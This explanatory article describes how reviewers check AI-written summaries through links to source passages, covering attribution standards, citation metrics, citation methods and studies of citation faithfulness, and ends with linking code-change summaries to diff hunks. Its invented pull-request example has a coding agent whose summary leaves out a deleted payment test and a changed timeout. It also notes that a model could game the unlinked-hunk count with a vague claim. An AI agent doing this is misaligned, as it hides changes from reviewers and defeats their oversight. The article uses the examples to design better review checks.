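# Spot-checking AI summaries through links to their sources

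## What a linked summary is and what checking one involves

A linked summary is a summary in which individual statements link to the parts of the source they are based on. The link may be a small numeral that opens a web page, or a reference to a single line of a log file. AI search engines attach such links to their answers. Like footnotes, the links let a reader who doubts a statement look up the evidence without reading the whole source. Researchers use several terms for the practice. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on it and found that 75% used the term "citing" evidence, 62% "attributing" text to it and 13% "quoting" it, with some papers using more than one term.

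### Why reviewers read the summary and not the source

Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, estimated from 190 studies that adults read English non-fiction silently at about 238 words a minute. At that rate, a 10,000-word report takes about 42 minutes to read and a 250-word summary takes about one. An AI system can write many such summaries in moments, but *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that establishing whether one is reliable may mean reading the original sources, reproducing a result or asking another expert. The paper adds that checking time depends on how new the material is, how much the reviewer knows and what would follow from a mistake, so the gap between machine and human speed is not a fixed ratio. Better models may not close the gap, because they can help with checking but also produce more material to check.

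Software companies already have figures on what happens to review when output grows. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, bundles of edits that a colleague traditionally reads before they go into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company as its AI-written code increased. The share of pull requests that got at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers did not get faster, and the company kept pace by letting more changes skip human review. Coarse measures of quality held up. Programmers merged changes at the same rate as before, and reversals of earlier changes grew more slowly than changes overall, although reversals only reflect faults that somebody noticed.

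A wider study, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), covered between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Human reviewers left fewer and fewer comments per thousand changed lines on both human-written and AI-written code. The paper interprets this as a sign of reduced attention. That is plausible, but comment counts measure attention only indirectly, and cleaner code would also lower them.

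### Searching and judging

To check a statement, the reviewer has to find the relevant part of the source and then decide whether it supports the statement. A link shortens the search, but the reviewer still needs time to read the passage and compare it with the statement.

A link saves the reader more searching when it opens a shorter piece of text. In 43% of the papers that Schreieder and colleagues surveyed, the evidence was a whole document. It was a paragraph in another 40% and a sentence in only 12%.

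Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, measured how long checks take with different kinds of links. Three annotators judged 255 statements from each of three systems that summarise groups of news articles, without knowing which system had written what. A check took 31 seconds on average with links to passages, 14 with links to short stretches of text within a sentence, and 9 with a third system that tied every summary sentence to short verbatim quotations. Guan cautions that the third system also cited less text (22 tokens per statement against 34, a token being a word or a fragment of one), so shorter quotations alone may explain the last gain. The quality of the statements may also have contributed, since annotators found 89% of the third system's statements fully supported, against 68% for the passage-linking system, and confirming a good statement is probably quicker than searching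 a passage for support that is missing.

Even with the shortest links, checking a statement takes longer than reading the linked passage. Twenty-two tokens are about 17 words, which take some four seconds to read at Brysbaert's rate. The other five seconds go on reading the statement and comparing the two. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) found a similar pattern in an earlier comparison. One version of its method produced citations 45 times shorter, on average, than those of a method that cites longer passages, but annotators still needed roughly half as much time to check the results.

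Suppose the summary of the 10,000-word report contains 20 statements. Checking all of them would take a little over ten minutes at 31 seconds each, or three minutes at 9 seconds each, compared with 42 minutes to read the source. These figures are favourable because Guan's annotators worked on English news, and a clause in a contract or a step in a proof would take longer to judge.

Some tools also give a verdict on whether a claim is true. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) had people judge claims using either ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia or an explanation written by ChatGPT. They took 2.53 minutes per claim with the paragraphs and 1.01 minutes with the explanation, and were almost equally accurate (73% and 74%, against 59% with no help). The exception, according to the paper's subtitle, is when the models are "Convincingly Wrong". Someone who reads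 only the explanation has no independent evidence to compare it with, whereas a link to the source lets them check that evidence.

### Claims, passages and support

A *claim* is a single statement in a summary that a reader can judge true or false by itself. A sentence may contain several claims. "Cups can be made of glass or plastic" contains two, and a source might back only one. The *source passage* is the exact part of the source that a claim links to, such as a sentence, a table cell or a line. A passage *supports* a claim if a careful reader would accept the claim as a fair report of the passage.

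That definition follows a research standard called "attributable to identified sources", which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google developed in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). A system's statement s is attributable to the passages P that the system supplies if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s".

The test needs a statement that makes sense out of context. "He was 25 years old" does not, because nobody can tell who "he" is or which year is meant. Annotators therefore judge the full meaning the sentence has in its context, for example that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A passage with his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date, November 1968, supports this claim, even though the reader has to work out his age from the two dates. The standard allows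 simple reasoning of this kind. Judging a claim gets harder when the reader must bring in outside knowledge. Rashkin and colleagues pair the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, with a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that every figure refers to the cinema version.

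The standard is otherwise strict. Annotators first see the statement without its source and decide whether they understand it, because people who can see the source tend to use it to fill gaps in a vague sentence. Then they see the source and decide whether it supports all of the information. They answer "no" if the wording is misleading, important context is missing or a detail has changed slightly. People still disagree on such cases, so Rashkin and colleagues asked five annotators about each example. Guan's three annotators reached an agreement score (kappa) of 0.68, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

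### An invented example

Suppose that an online shop has a short incident report. The report, the shop and the summary are all invented.

1. "The outage began at 09:14 and ended at 10:02."
2. "A configuration change at 09:10 is the likely cause; the review is not finished."
3. "About 3% of requests failed."
4. "Eleven customer orders were lost."

An AI system turns these four lines into a summary of five claims, four of them with links.

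| Claim in the summary | Link | What a check finds |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The outage lasted 48 minutes | Line 1 | The claim holds |
| (b) A configuration change caused it | Line 2 | The summary drops the hedge "likely" |
| (c) About 3% of requests failed | Line 1 | The claim is right, but the evidence is in line 3 |
| (d) The change was rolled back | Line 2 | Nothing in the source supports the claim |
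| (e) The review is still under way | None | Line 2 supports the claim, but there is no link |

Claim (a) requires a subtraction, which the "According to" test allows. Claim (b) is the easiest to accept without careful checking. A reviewer who opens line 2 sees "configuration change" and "cause" where the summary led them to look, and notices "likely" and the unfinished review only by reading more slowly.

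Following the links doesn't distinguish the 3% figure in (c) from the rollback in (d), since neither linked line mentions the claim's subject. To learn that the figure is merely mislinked and the rollback has no basis in the source, the reviewer must search the rest of the source, which is the work the link was supposed to save. That search takes almost no time in a source of four lines, but much longer in one of forty pages.

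The summary omits the lost orders in line 4. A reviewer could open every link and not learn of them, because no claim links to that line.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Two measures describe how well a summary's links work. *Citation recall* is the share of claims that their linked sources fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of links that lead to a source supporting the linked claim. Both definitions come from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), which applied them to whole sentences. Its audit of four search engines found average recall of 51.5% and average precision of 74.5%.

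In the outage summary, only claim (a) has a link that supports it. There are five claims, so recall is 1/5, or 20%. There are four links, so precision is 1/4, or 25%.

Liu and colleagues score recall and precision separately because a system can raise recall by linking indiscriminately. Suppose the outage summary linked each of its five claims to all four lines of the source. Claims (a), (c) and (e) would then have their evidence among their links, and recall would rise to 3/5. But only three of the 20 links would support their claims, so precision would drop to 15%, and the reviewer would have to read the whole source to check each claim.

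Partial support needs a rule of its own. Liu and colleagues imagine a sentence on the health benefits of cycling, better cardiovascular health and lower cholesterol, with one source for each benefit. Neither source covers the whole sentence, yet together they do, and it would be odd to punish the system for combining them. Their formula for precision is

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{T_{fs} + T_{ps}}{N}$$

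where $N$ is the number of links and $T_{fs}$ the number that fully support their statement. $T_{ps}$ counts partly supporting links, but only where the statement's links together support all of it and no single one does so alone. The rule does not rescue claim (b). Line 2 is its only link, and line 2 leaves the cause open.

Neither measure reflects the omission of the lost orders. If the system deleted claims (b) and (d), moved (c)'s link to line 3 and linked (e) to line 2, recall and precision would both be 100%, but the reader would still not know that customers had lost eleven orders.

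### Supported and true

A reviewer can check whether line 2 supports a claim by reading only the line and the claim, but whether the claim is true depends on what happened to the servers. Suppose the shop finishes its review and finds that a faulty disk caused the outage. Line 2 would still support the claim "a configuration change is the likely cause", but a summary containing that claim would have misled its readers. If the review instead confirms that the configuration change caused the outage, claim (b) is true, even though line 2 never supported it.

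Wikipedia's editors made this distinction long before language models wrote summaries, and Liu and colleagues took the term "verifiability" from them. Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check that the material in an article comes from a reliable published source. Even an editor who is certain of a fact may not add it until such a source exists. The policy once used the phrase "verifiability, not truth" for this rule. A cited source must also "directly support" the text, which means that the information must appear explicitly in the source.

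The research standard adopts the idea with two changes. Wikipedia requires in-line citations for quotations and for material that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. Liu and colleagues want a source for every generated statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because a generated statement may be wrong and what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. The second change is that Rashkin and colleagues take the source as given and leave its quality to separate measures, whereas Wikipedia's editors have to judge whether a source is reliable. A summary that faithfully repeats a bad source can therefore get a perfect score on their test.

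### When a link helps

Links are one answer to a more general problem: people tend to accept what an AI system tells them once it comes with an explanation. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. In a maze, for example, if a system says only that a route to the exit exists, the person must trust it or solve the maze. If the system draws the route, the person can trace it in seconds and notice if it runs through a wall. But a faulty route does not prove that there is no good one, just as an empty line 1 does not prove the 3% figure wrong.

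Most explanations don't let a person check an answer the way the drawn route does. Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments, among them predicting apartment prices and spotting fake reviews, and judge that the explanations allowed verification in five. They credited the explanations with making person and machine together better than either alone only in those five. They sorted the tasks themselves after the results were published, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a new experiment would be. One of the rare useful cases they name is a short extract from a trusted source that answers a factual question, which is very close to a good link in a summary.

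The outage summary also has links, on four out of five claims, so it looks well documented to anyone who doesn't open them. The question is when such links help a reviewer find errors and when they only make the reviewer more confident in a faulty summary. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) suggests the second outcome is possible. In the study, 303 people saw chatbot answers with no links, relevant links or randomly chosen ones. They trusted answers with links more, even when the links were random, and they checked the links on fewer than one in ten of the answers that had any.

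## Attaching a source passage to each claim

An AI system can link a claim to a source passage before, during or after writing the claim. The timing determines which faults a reviewer still needs to check for. Several methods ensure that the linked passage exists, but none ensures that it supports the claim unless the claim repeats the passage word for word.

Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search step collects passages that look relevant to a question, software adds them to the model's prompt, and the model then writes its answer. Summarizing a single report doesn't require the search step because the user supplies the source. Schreieder and colleagues found that 58% of the methods that draw on outside sources fetch passages before the model writes, and 18% look for them afterward.

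### Citation marks in the running text

The simplest method is to have software number the passages in the prompt and instruct the model to end each sentence with the number of the passage that supports it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave their models five numbered passages and told them to use nothing else, to end every sentence with exactly one number, and to answer "I don't know" if the passages were insufficient. Command R+, which Cohere trained for this kind of work, follows a longer routine, according to Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. It predicts which passages are relevant, predicts which ones to cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes one with them.

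This method doesn't guarantee correct links. The model generates citation marks in the same way as the rest of the text, so it can leave one out, cite a passage number that doesn't exist or, as in claim (c) of the outage summary, cite the wrong passage. Without sources in the prompt, models have invented entire references. Wallat and colleagues recall that early versions of ChatGPT commonly produced broken links and fictitious titles and authors.

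A small model can answer reasonably well and still cite very badly. In an experiment in *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026), the open model Llama-3.1-8B answered 6,808 questions that each require several documents. It got 55% of the answers right but cited exactly the required documents in only 0.1% of cases. The scoring was harsh, since citing only some of the right documents counted as a failure, as did writing "from Document 1" instead of using the citation mark.

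### Numbered sentences

Software can rule out invented passages by cutting up the source before the model sees it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, offers this as a feature of its programming interface, which Willison (2025), in *Anthropic's new Citations API*, described as new in January of that year. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for the feature, sets out the procedure:

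1. The developer supplies documents and switches citations on.
2. Software splits the text into sentences, or keeps the blocks that the developer has marked out.
3. The model writes its answer and adds, in a fixed format, the positions of the sentences behind each claim. It can join neighbouring sentences to cite a whole paragraph.
4. Software reads those positions, copies the sentences out of the document and returns them next to the claim, with character positions for plain text or page numbers for a PDF.

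The model never retypes the quotation, so it cannot misquote. In an earlier version of its documentation, Anthropic described the citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". In the outage example, this guarantee would prevent a link to line 7, since the report has only four lines, but it would not prevent the link from the 3% figure to line 1, because line 1 exists.

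The guarantee doesn't cover the number of links either. Anthropic tells developers who extract data fields from a document to check that each field has a value and at least one citation, because the interface ensures neither. Responses to prompts for structured data alone may contain few citations or none. Scanned pages without extractable text cannot be cited. Anthropic also claims that the feature picks more relevant quotations than prompting does, but the documentation gives no figures.

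A model can cite real sentences that are not enough to support its answer. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, gave three models a question, its answer and a source with numbered sentences, and asked for the numbers of the sentences that contributed to the answer. They then asked the question again with only those sentences as the source. The answer stayed the same in 65% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

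Symbolic references, discussed below as a way of showing sources, apply the same principle to single values instead of quotations. Software copies each value from the data into the text.

### Choosing passages before writing

A system can also select source passages before writing the summary. It assigns passages to each planned sentence, and the model writes the sentence from those passages. The link then records which passages the model was given, so the model doesn't have to identify them afterwards.

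Menick and colleagues presented an early related system, GopherCite, in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). Schreieder and colleagues use it as their example of text that includes excerpts from its evidence. *Attribute First, then Generate*, the source of the very short citations in the previous section, is named for the order of its steps.

Applied to the outage report, such a system would select line 3, have the model rewrite it as "About 3% of requests failed" and store line 3 as the link. That would make the wrong link in claim (c) very unlikely. The invented rollback in claim (d) would be less likely, since no passage mentions one, although the model might still add it while rewriting line 2. Claim (b) could stay the same, because the model could still drop the word "likely" when rewriting. If the system didn't select line 4, the summary would leave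 out the lost orders, because the model that writes the text would never receive that line.

Tighter control over the evidence can make the answers slightly worse. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) has a model generate an executable program that produces the text, which lets developers inspect and correct individual steps. On two sets of questions, the method raised a combined score for document-level citation quality by 20.4% and 39.0%, but the correctness of the answers fell by 2% and 7.1%. The loss looked smaller when people or stronger models scored the answers, so part of it may come from the automatic measure.

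### Links added to finished text

A system can also look for evidence after the summary is written. It splits the text into claims, searches the source for the passage most similar to each claim, and attaches that passage. This method works on any text, including one a person wrote, and requires no change to the summarizing model.

The passage exists, because a search can only return text in its index. But a search for the closest passage returns something even when no passage supports the claim. The rollback in claim (d) may have gotten its link this way, since line 2 is the only line in the report that mentions a change. Some systems therefore add a step, often using a judge model, to check whether the passage supports the claim, and the result is only as reliable as that check.

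Similarity is also a poor guide to what a reader needs. Lin and colleagues selected the 10% of each document closest in meaning to the question and asked GPT-4o the question again with only that text. The model gave the same answer as before in 49% to 78% of cases, depending on the dataset.

### Citing while writing or afterwards

In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared adding citations during writing with adding them afterwards on four datasets, using the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model for almost every method. Both main measures use a list of reference citations for each item. *Correctness* is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the system's citations that are on the list) and recall (the share of the listed citations that the system found). *Coverage* is the share of the listed citations that appear in the response. Both measures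 differ from Liu and colleagues' citation recall and precision, because a passage can support a claim without being on the list. Coverage needs particular caution because the paper defines it in almost the same words as recall but reports very different values for the two.

The table gives correctness first and coverage second. "Plain" methods add a search step to the model. The "advanced" method for citing while writing also prompts the model to reason step by step. The "advanced" method for citing afterwards searches repeatedly and verifies its citations.

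| Dataset | Plain, while writing | Plain, afterwards | Advanced, while writing | Advanced, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 32% / 34% | 34% / 62% | 21% / 37% | 42% / 75% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 17% / 58% | 9% / 78% | 12% / 65% | 12% / 78% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28% / 80% | 27% / 81% | 27% / 97% | 26% / 99% |
| FEVER (checking facts) | 77% / 70% | 67% / 75% | 94% / 27% | 77% / 74% |

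Citing afterwards had higher coverage in all eight comparisons. Citing while writing was more often correct in six, sometimes by less than one percentage point. Saxena and colleagues call this a consistent trade-off, but it is large only on FEVER, where the advanced method that cites while writing reached 94% correctness but missed nearly three quarters of the listed citations. On ALCE, citing afterwards scored higher on both measures.

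Two librarians with experience in checking AI citations also judged 100 responses for each combination of method and dataset. They found every claim backed by its source in 78% of responses when the system added citations after writing, and in 69% when it cited while writing. They found citations that were invented or lay outside the reference collection in 37% of responses when the system cited afterwards, and in 41% when it cited while writing. Saxena and colleagues conclude that high-stakes applications should normally cite afterwards, and that citing while writing suits strict fact-checking, where precision matters most.

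The paper supports that advice only weakly. The advanced methods differ in more than their timing, and the researchers had to adapt each dataset so that both approaches could run on it. One result contradicts their finding that a search step helps most. On ALCE, the model that added citations after writing reached 88% correctness and perfect precision without search, compared with 34% correctness with search. This large reversal may come from the adapted set-up.

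A wrong link takes a reviewer more time than a missing one, because the reviewer reads the linked passage and then still has to search the source.

### Training models to cite

Developers can also train a model further so that it cites better without special instructions. Schreieder and colleagues found that 45% of the papers they surveyed used some form of training, most often on examples of the desired output. LongCite, from 2025, trains models to give fine-grained citations in answers about long documents. SelfCite, from the same year, is self-supervised, meaning it doesn't depend on examples labelled by people.

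In Saxena and colleagues' comparison, the 8-billion-parameter version of LongCite reached 25% correctness on ALCE, against 13% for the ordinary Llama model without a search step and 32% with one. On the long documents of LongBench-Cite, LongCite reached 13% correctness, against 10% for Llama without search and 17% with it. LongCite had the highest coverage on those documents, at 63%, against 11% for Llama without search and 58% with it. Training therefore helped, but adding a search step improved correctness more.

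Training improves a model's links on average, but any one link may still be bad, and a reviewer can't tell from the link itself whether it is good.

### How long the passage should be

Most researchers link claims to documents or paragraphs. Only 2% of the papers in Schreieder and colleagues' survey link to single words or word fragments, but work on sentences and smaller units is growing faster than work on larger ones.

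Shorter passages are quicker to read but may leave out words that change the meaning. In the outage report, a link from claim (b) to the phrase "a configuration change at 09:10" would hide both the word "likely" and the unfinished review, so the reviewer would see a perfect match. A link to the whole line would at least show the hedge.

Lin and colleagues found the same problem when they showed readers short extracts from real documents. One extract from a police file named a man as both the involved and the reporting officer, and readers could not tell whether he had used force himself. Another extract mentioned Amazon, which readers didn't need because they had already worked out whose 29,239 employees the text meant. The right length therefore depends partly on what the reader already knows.

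Some claims need several passages, like the one about George Harrison's age, and those passages may be pages apart. A system that allows only one continuous passage per claim must either leave out some of the evidence or link to everything in between. In 64% of the papers in the survey, a claim can have more than one citation.

A sentence is a reasonable default passage to cite for most text, and Anthropic's feature uses it. Developers can set their own blocks for lists and transcripts, where sentence boundaries are of little use.

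### Agreement and origin

Even when a reviewer opens a link and finds that the passage backs the claim, the system may not have taken the claim from there. Wallat and colleagues imagine a model that is asked "What is the capital of Germany?" and given two documents, one of which says that the capital is Berlin. The model answers "Berlin" and cites that document. Its output would be the same whether it got the answer from the document or produced it from its training data and then cited a document that happened to agree.

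Wallat and colleagues call a citation *correct* if the passage supports the statement, and *faithful* if the passage also had a part in producing it. Formally, a citation $(s, a_j)$ of document $a_j$ for statement $s$ is faithful if

- $a_j$ belongs to the set $A$ of documents the model received,
- $a_j$ supports $s$, and
- $a_j$ causally affected $s$.

Post-rationalisation is when a model produces an answer without regard to the documents and then looks for one to cite. By this definition, links added to finished text can never be faithful, because the search for them has no influence on the writing. Citations that the model writes along with the text may be faithful, but they are not guaranteed to be.

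#### Planting words in the wrong passage

Under this definition, adding irrelevant text should not change the citations if the answer stays the same. To test this, Wallat and colleagues had Command R+ answer questions from Wikipedia passages. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited, usually two to four tokens long, appended it to a different passage and ran the model again. Adding the words "Emperor penguin" to a passage doesn't make it evidence about penguins, so citing it suggests that the model matches words.

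The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from a random document, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues summarise this as "up to 57% of the citations", which is easy to misread as meaning that 57% of the citations a user sees are unfaithful. The 57% is a share only of cases in which the researchers had planted a phrase and the model repeated the statement.

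Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control to measure how often the model cited the same passage without the planted text. In one example, they asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited the article about him. They then copied four words from the answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

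When the words were planted in relevant passages that the model had not cited, the citation moved for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three Wikipedia datasets, and for 2.9% on a dataset of web pages. In the control, without the planted words, it never moved. The model cited passages it had already used for something else 79% to 90% of the time after the planting, but this is not evidence that the planted words attracted citations, because it had cited all of those passages before.

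These rates are well below the 57% for Command R+, but the experiments differ in several ways. Khan and Bhuyan counted every answer, whether or not it contained the planted words, and they chose the phrases by a different rule.

They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever its final answer was right. The agents' rates were within five percentage points of the original model's, some higher and some lower. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, and the agents could not run their own searches. Within those limits, the results suggest that training a model to answer correctly doesn't teach it to cite the passage it used.

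The planting test can't establish whether the model took its answer from the right article. If the citation moves, the link depends on wording, but the model may still have used the right article. Even if the citation stays put, the model may have produced the answer from its training data and matched it to that article.

#### Looking inside the model

Van Dort and Heuss looked for where citations originate in a model's internal computations. They ran Llama-3.1-8B twice on the same question, once with a relevant document such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the internal activity from one run into the other and checked whether this made the model more or less likely to add a citation mark.

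Whether the model included a citation depended heavily on an early signal in its computation that the name in the question, "Uganda", also appeared in the document. Changing that signal was enough to restore or remove the citation, even though the wording of the question stayed the same. The part of the computation that represented the answer mattered less than the researchers had expected. They conclude that the model may determine whether to cite in parallel with writing the answer, not as a result of it. Their evidence comes from one small model and questions about single facts, so larger models may work differently.

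#### When origin matters to a reviewer

If a reader opens a link and finds that the passage supports the claim, the check is complete, wherever the claim came from. Origin also doesn't matter when the reader checks randomly chosen claims to estimate how many in the summary have support.

Where a system gets its claims matters when a reviewer uses its results on some summaries to judge how it will do on others. Suppose a system has done well on summaries of familiar material, and a hospital then uses it to summarise a revised treatment guideline. If the system takes its claims from the source, its good record is some reason for confidence. If it has mostly repeated what it learned in training and found passages to match, it may give the old dose and link it to the paragraph on the new one. A hurried reader may not notice the difference, since the claim and the paragraph mention the same drug.

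Wallat and colleagues argue that legal and medical documents are so complex that even a careful reader may struggle to judge whether they support a claim, which makes it more important to know whether the model used them at all. When a faulty claim links to the passage it came from, the reviewer can also see what the system misread, which a passage added by a later search would not show.

### Testing what the answer depends on

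To get closer to the origin of a claim, ContextCite (2024) removes parts of the source and checks whether the model's output changes. Lin and colleagues group it with methods that rank pieces of text by a score, which ContextCite derives from the probabilities the model assigns to the next word. They object that the highest-scoring pieces may not be enough to produce the answer.

Their own system, BLIP, makes that its requirement. It works with any model and needs only the ability to send it questions, so a developer can add it to an existing system. Let $T$ be the source, $Q$ the question and $L$ the model, so that $A = L(T, Q)$ is the original answer. A selection of sentences $P$ from the source is a *verifiable provenance* if the model gives an equivalent answer when it sees only $P$:

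$$I(L(P, Q), A) = \text{True}$$

Here $I$ is a test of whether two answers mean the same, which a judge model usually carries out. The provenance is *minimal* if removing any single sentence $s$ changes the answer:

$$I(L(P \setminus s, Q), A) = \text{False} \quad \text{for every } s \in P$$

Deleting sentences one at a time from a complete document would satisfy both conditions, but for documents of about 9,000 tokens it took more than two hours and cost over 100 times as much as the original question. BLIP shortens the search:

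1. It divides the source into 20 blocks of equal size and ranks them by how closely they match the question and the answer.
2. It asks the question with only the top block, then with the top two, and so on, until the original answer returns. If this takes too long, it switches to a binary search, halving the range of possible block counts each time.
3. It goes through the remaining sentences from last to first, deletes one and asks again. If the answer stays the same, the sentence stays out and the next attempt removes two at once, then four. If the answer changes, the sentences go back in.
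4. It repeats the pass until nothing more can go.

For the question "What share of requests failed?", this procedure should reduce the four lines of the outage report to line 3.

On five datasets, the passages that remained made up between 3% and 11% of the source. Finding them took four to ten seconds and added 1.1 to 1.4 times the cost of the original question. Those figures are for one question and one answer. A summary with 20 claims would need a search for each, adding 22 to 28 times the cost of one question unless the searches can share work.

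#### What the guarantee covers

BLIP accepts only passages that reproduce the answer, so its design guarantees a perfect score on that measure, where the best alternative scored 74%. The results on questions about tables are more informative, because the researchers knew exactly which rows held the evidence. BLIP's selection always contained the right rows and matched them exactly in 96% to 100% of cases. GPT-4o, when simply asked for the evidence, matched them exactly in 62% to 79%.

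Lin and colleagues note that a passage sufficient for the model may not be sufficient for a person. For example, the average of the numbers 1 to 5 is 3, and a model that sees only the number 3 will give the same average, but nobody could check the calculation from that number alone. Similarly, a question about a paper's year of publication might lead to a reference list entry that happens to have the same year. For such cases, BLIP can return several passages so that the user can reject the accidental ones. Asking for up to five raised the cost from about 1.3 to 1.8 times that of the original question. The test also doesn't show whether the answer is right. If the model misread the full document, BLIP looks for the shortest text that makes it repeat the mistake, which may show the reviewer where it went wrong.

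The test doesn't always show which passage the model used. A source can state the same fact in two places, and BLIP may keep the one the model didn't use. If the model can answer from its training data alone, deleting sentences won't change the answer, and BLIP could remove the whole source. That result would still be useful, because it would show that the answer doesn't depend on the source.

#### The user study

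The project grew out of work with journalists on California police records, about 1.5 million pages from more than 3,500 cases. The journalists often read dozens of pages to check an extracted name. Lin and colleagues tested whether BLIP's passages help people judge answers by giving eight participants a police report, a legal document, a scientific paper and a financial document. For each document, the participants saw one answer with BLIP's passages, one with passages from an ordinary search and one with no passages.

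The participants rated the usefulness of BLIP's passages at 4.75 out of 5 on average, and the search results at 3.1. They said BLIP's passages contained the right amount of information in 82% of cases, compared with 21% for the search results. Without usable passages, they searched by keyword, typically trying two searches and skimming about 18 matches. They also asked for highlighted keywords in longer passages, and the researchers suggest a control for showing more or less of the surrounding text.

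Only eight people rated how useful they found the passages, and the study did not count how many wrong answers they caught. It is therefore unclear whether BLIP's passages make people better at finding errors or only more comfortable with the answer. The researchers put review effort at 3% to 12% of the document with BLIP, against 26% to 65% when a model names its own sentences. They calculated these figures from the length of the passages, assuming that a reviewer reads the whole document whenever a passage fails to reproduce the answer. In practice, a reviewer may not notice the failure.

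## Linking summaries of code changes and agent work to the record

When a programmer or an AI agent changes a program, version-control software can list the differences between the old files and the new ones. Programmers call this list a diff. It marks each removed line with a minus sign and each added line with a plus sign. A hunk is one block of neighbouring changed lines, which the software displays with a few unchanged lines around it. CodeBuddy's *Diff Review*, the documentation of a coding assistant, gives three unchanged lines on each side, as in this invented hunk:

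```diff
  database: orders
  pool_size: 20
  timeout_seconds: 5
- retries: 0
+ retries: 3
  log_level: info
  region: eu
  currency: eur
```

A summary of a code change can link each claim to one or more hunks, just as a summary of a report links claims to sentences.

### Counting the hunks that no claim mentions

Suppose the online shop from the outage example asks a coding agent to make sure that orders survive a database failure. The agent submits a pull request with 12 hunks and a summary that makes seven claims.

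| Claim | Linked hunks |
|---|---|
| (a) The shop retries a failed order up to three times | 1, 6 |
| (b) Orders that still fail go into a queue | 2, 3 |
| (c) A job resubmits queued orders every five minutes | 4, 5 |
| (d) Each retry adds a line to the log | 8 |
| (e) New tests cover the retries and the queue | 9, 10 |
| (f) Nothing changes for orders that succeed the first time | 1 |
| (g) The shop no longer loses orders in an outage | 2 |

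The claims link to nine different hunks. If $H$ is the set of all hunks and $L(c)$ the set that claim $c$ links to, the unlinked hunks are

$$U = H \setminus \bigcup_{c} L(c) = \{7, 11, 12\}$$

A program can list the hunks that the summary doesn't link to, without using a language model. The reviewer reads these first, because a reviewer who only followed the links would miss them. In this example, hunk 7 raises the time limit for card payments from 10 to 30 seconds, hunk 11 deletes a payment test, and hunk 12 upgrades a library. None of the three has an obvious connection to lost orders, and the deleted test may be the one that hunk 7 would have broken.

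A list of every sentence in a report that no claim cites would be of little use, because a summary is supposed to leave out most sentences. In a pull request, though, every hunk becomes part of the product, so the reviewer has a reason to ask about each one.

The count of unlinked hunks can miss changes that the summary leaves out. If hunk 1 also removed a check on the order total, the program would still count the whole hunk as covered. Counting changed lines instead would help only if the links also pointed to individual lines. A model could also reduce the count to zero by writing "various improvements" and linking the phrase to all 12 hunks. The diff also contains only what the agent changed. If the shop's phone app saves orders with separate code that the agent never touched, there is no hunk to list, and the reviewer faces the same difficulty as with an omission from a prose summary.

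### What current review tools link

GitHub, a site where many programmers store and review code, offers summaries by its Copilot assistant. According to GitHub, Copilot writes an overview paragraph and a bulleted list of key changes, "linked to the respective lines of code where those changes occur". GitHub excludes files with more than 400 added and deleted lines, and it has observed that summaries of large pull requests cover only the first 30 files. Reviewers are most likely to want help with changes of that size, and a list of the changed sections that the summary doesn't link to would at least show them what it had skipped.

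Other tools start from the code and attach text to it. Cognition's *Devin Review* describes a tool that groups related edits from different files, puts the hunks in a logical order, and explains each one beside the diff. CodeRabbit, another maker of review software, puts foundational changes before the code that depends on them and writes a plain-language summary for each range of code. GitHub's *Grouping changes in a pull request with Copilot in public preview* (2025) announced a similar grouping feature. Because each explanation is next to the code it describes, the reader doesn't need to follow a link, and a hunk without an explanation should be easy to spot.

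The list of hunks should come from the raw diff because a review tool can leave some changes out of its analysis. Devin Review, for example, displays the number of changed lines in files that a project marks as machine-generated, but doesn't analyse the changes. It reads those marks from the version under review, so a pull request can exempt its own files from analysis. Cognition prevents this in its automatic approvals by accepting only marks that existed before the change.

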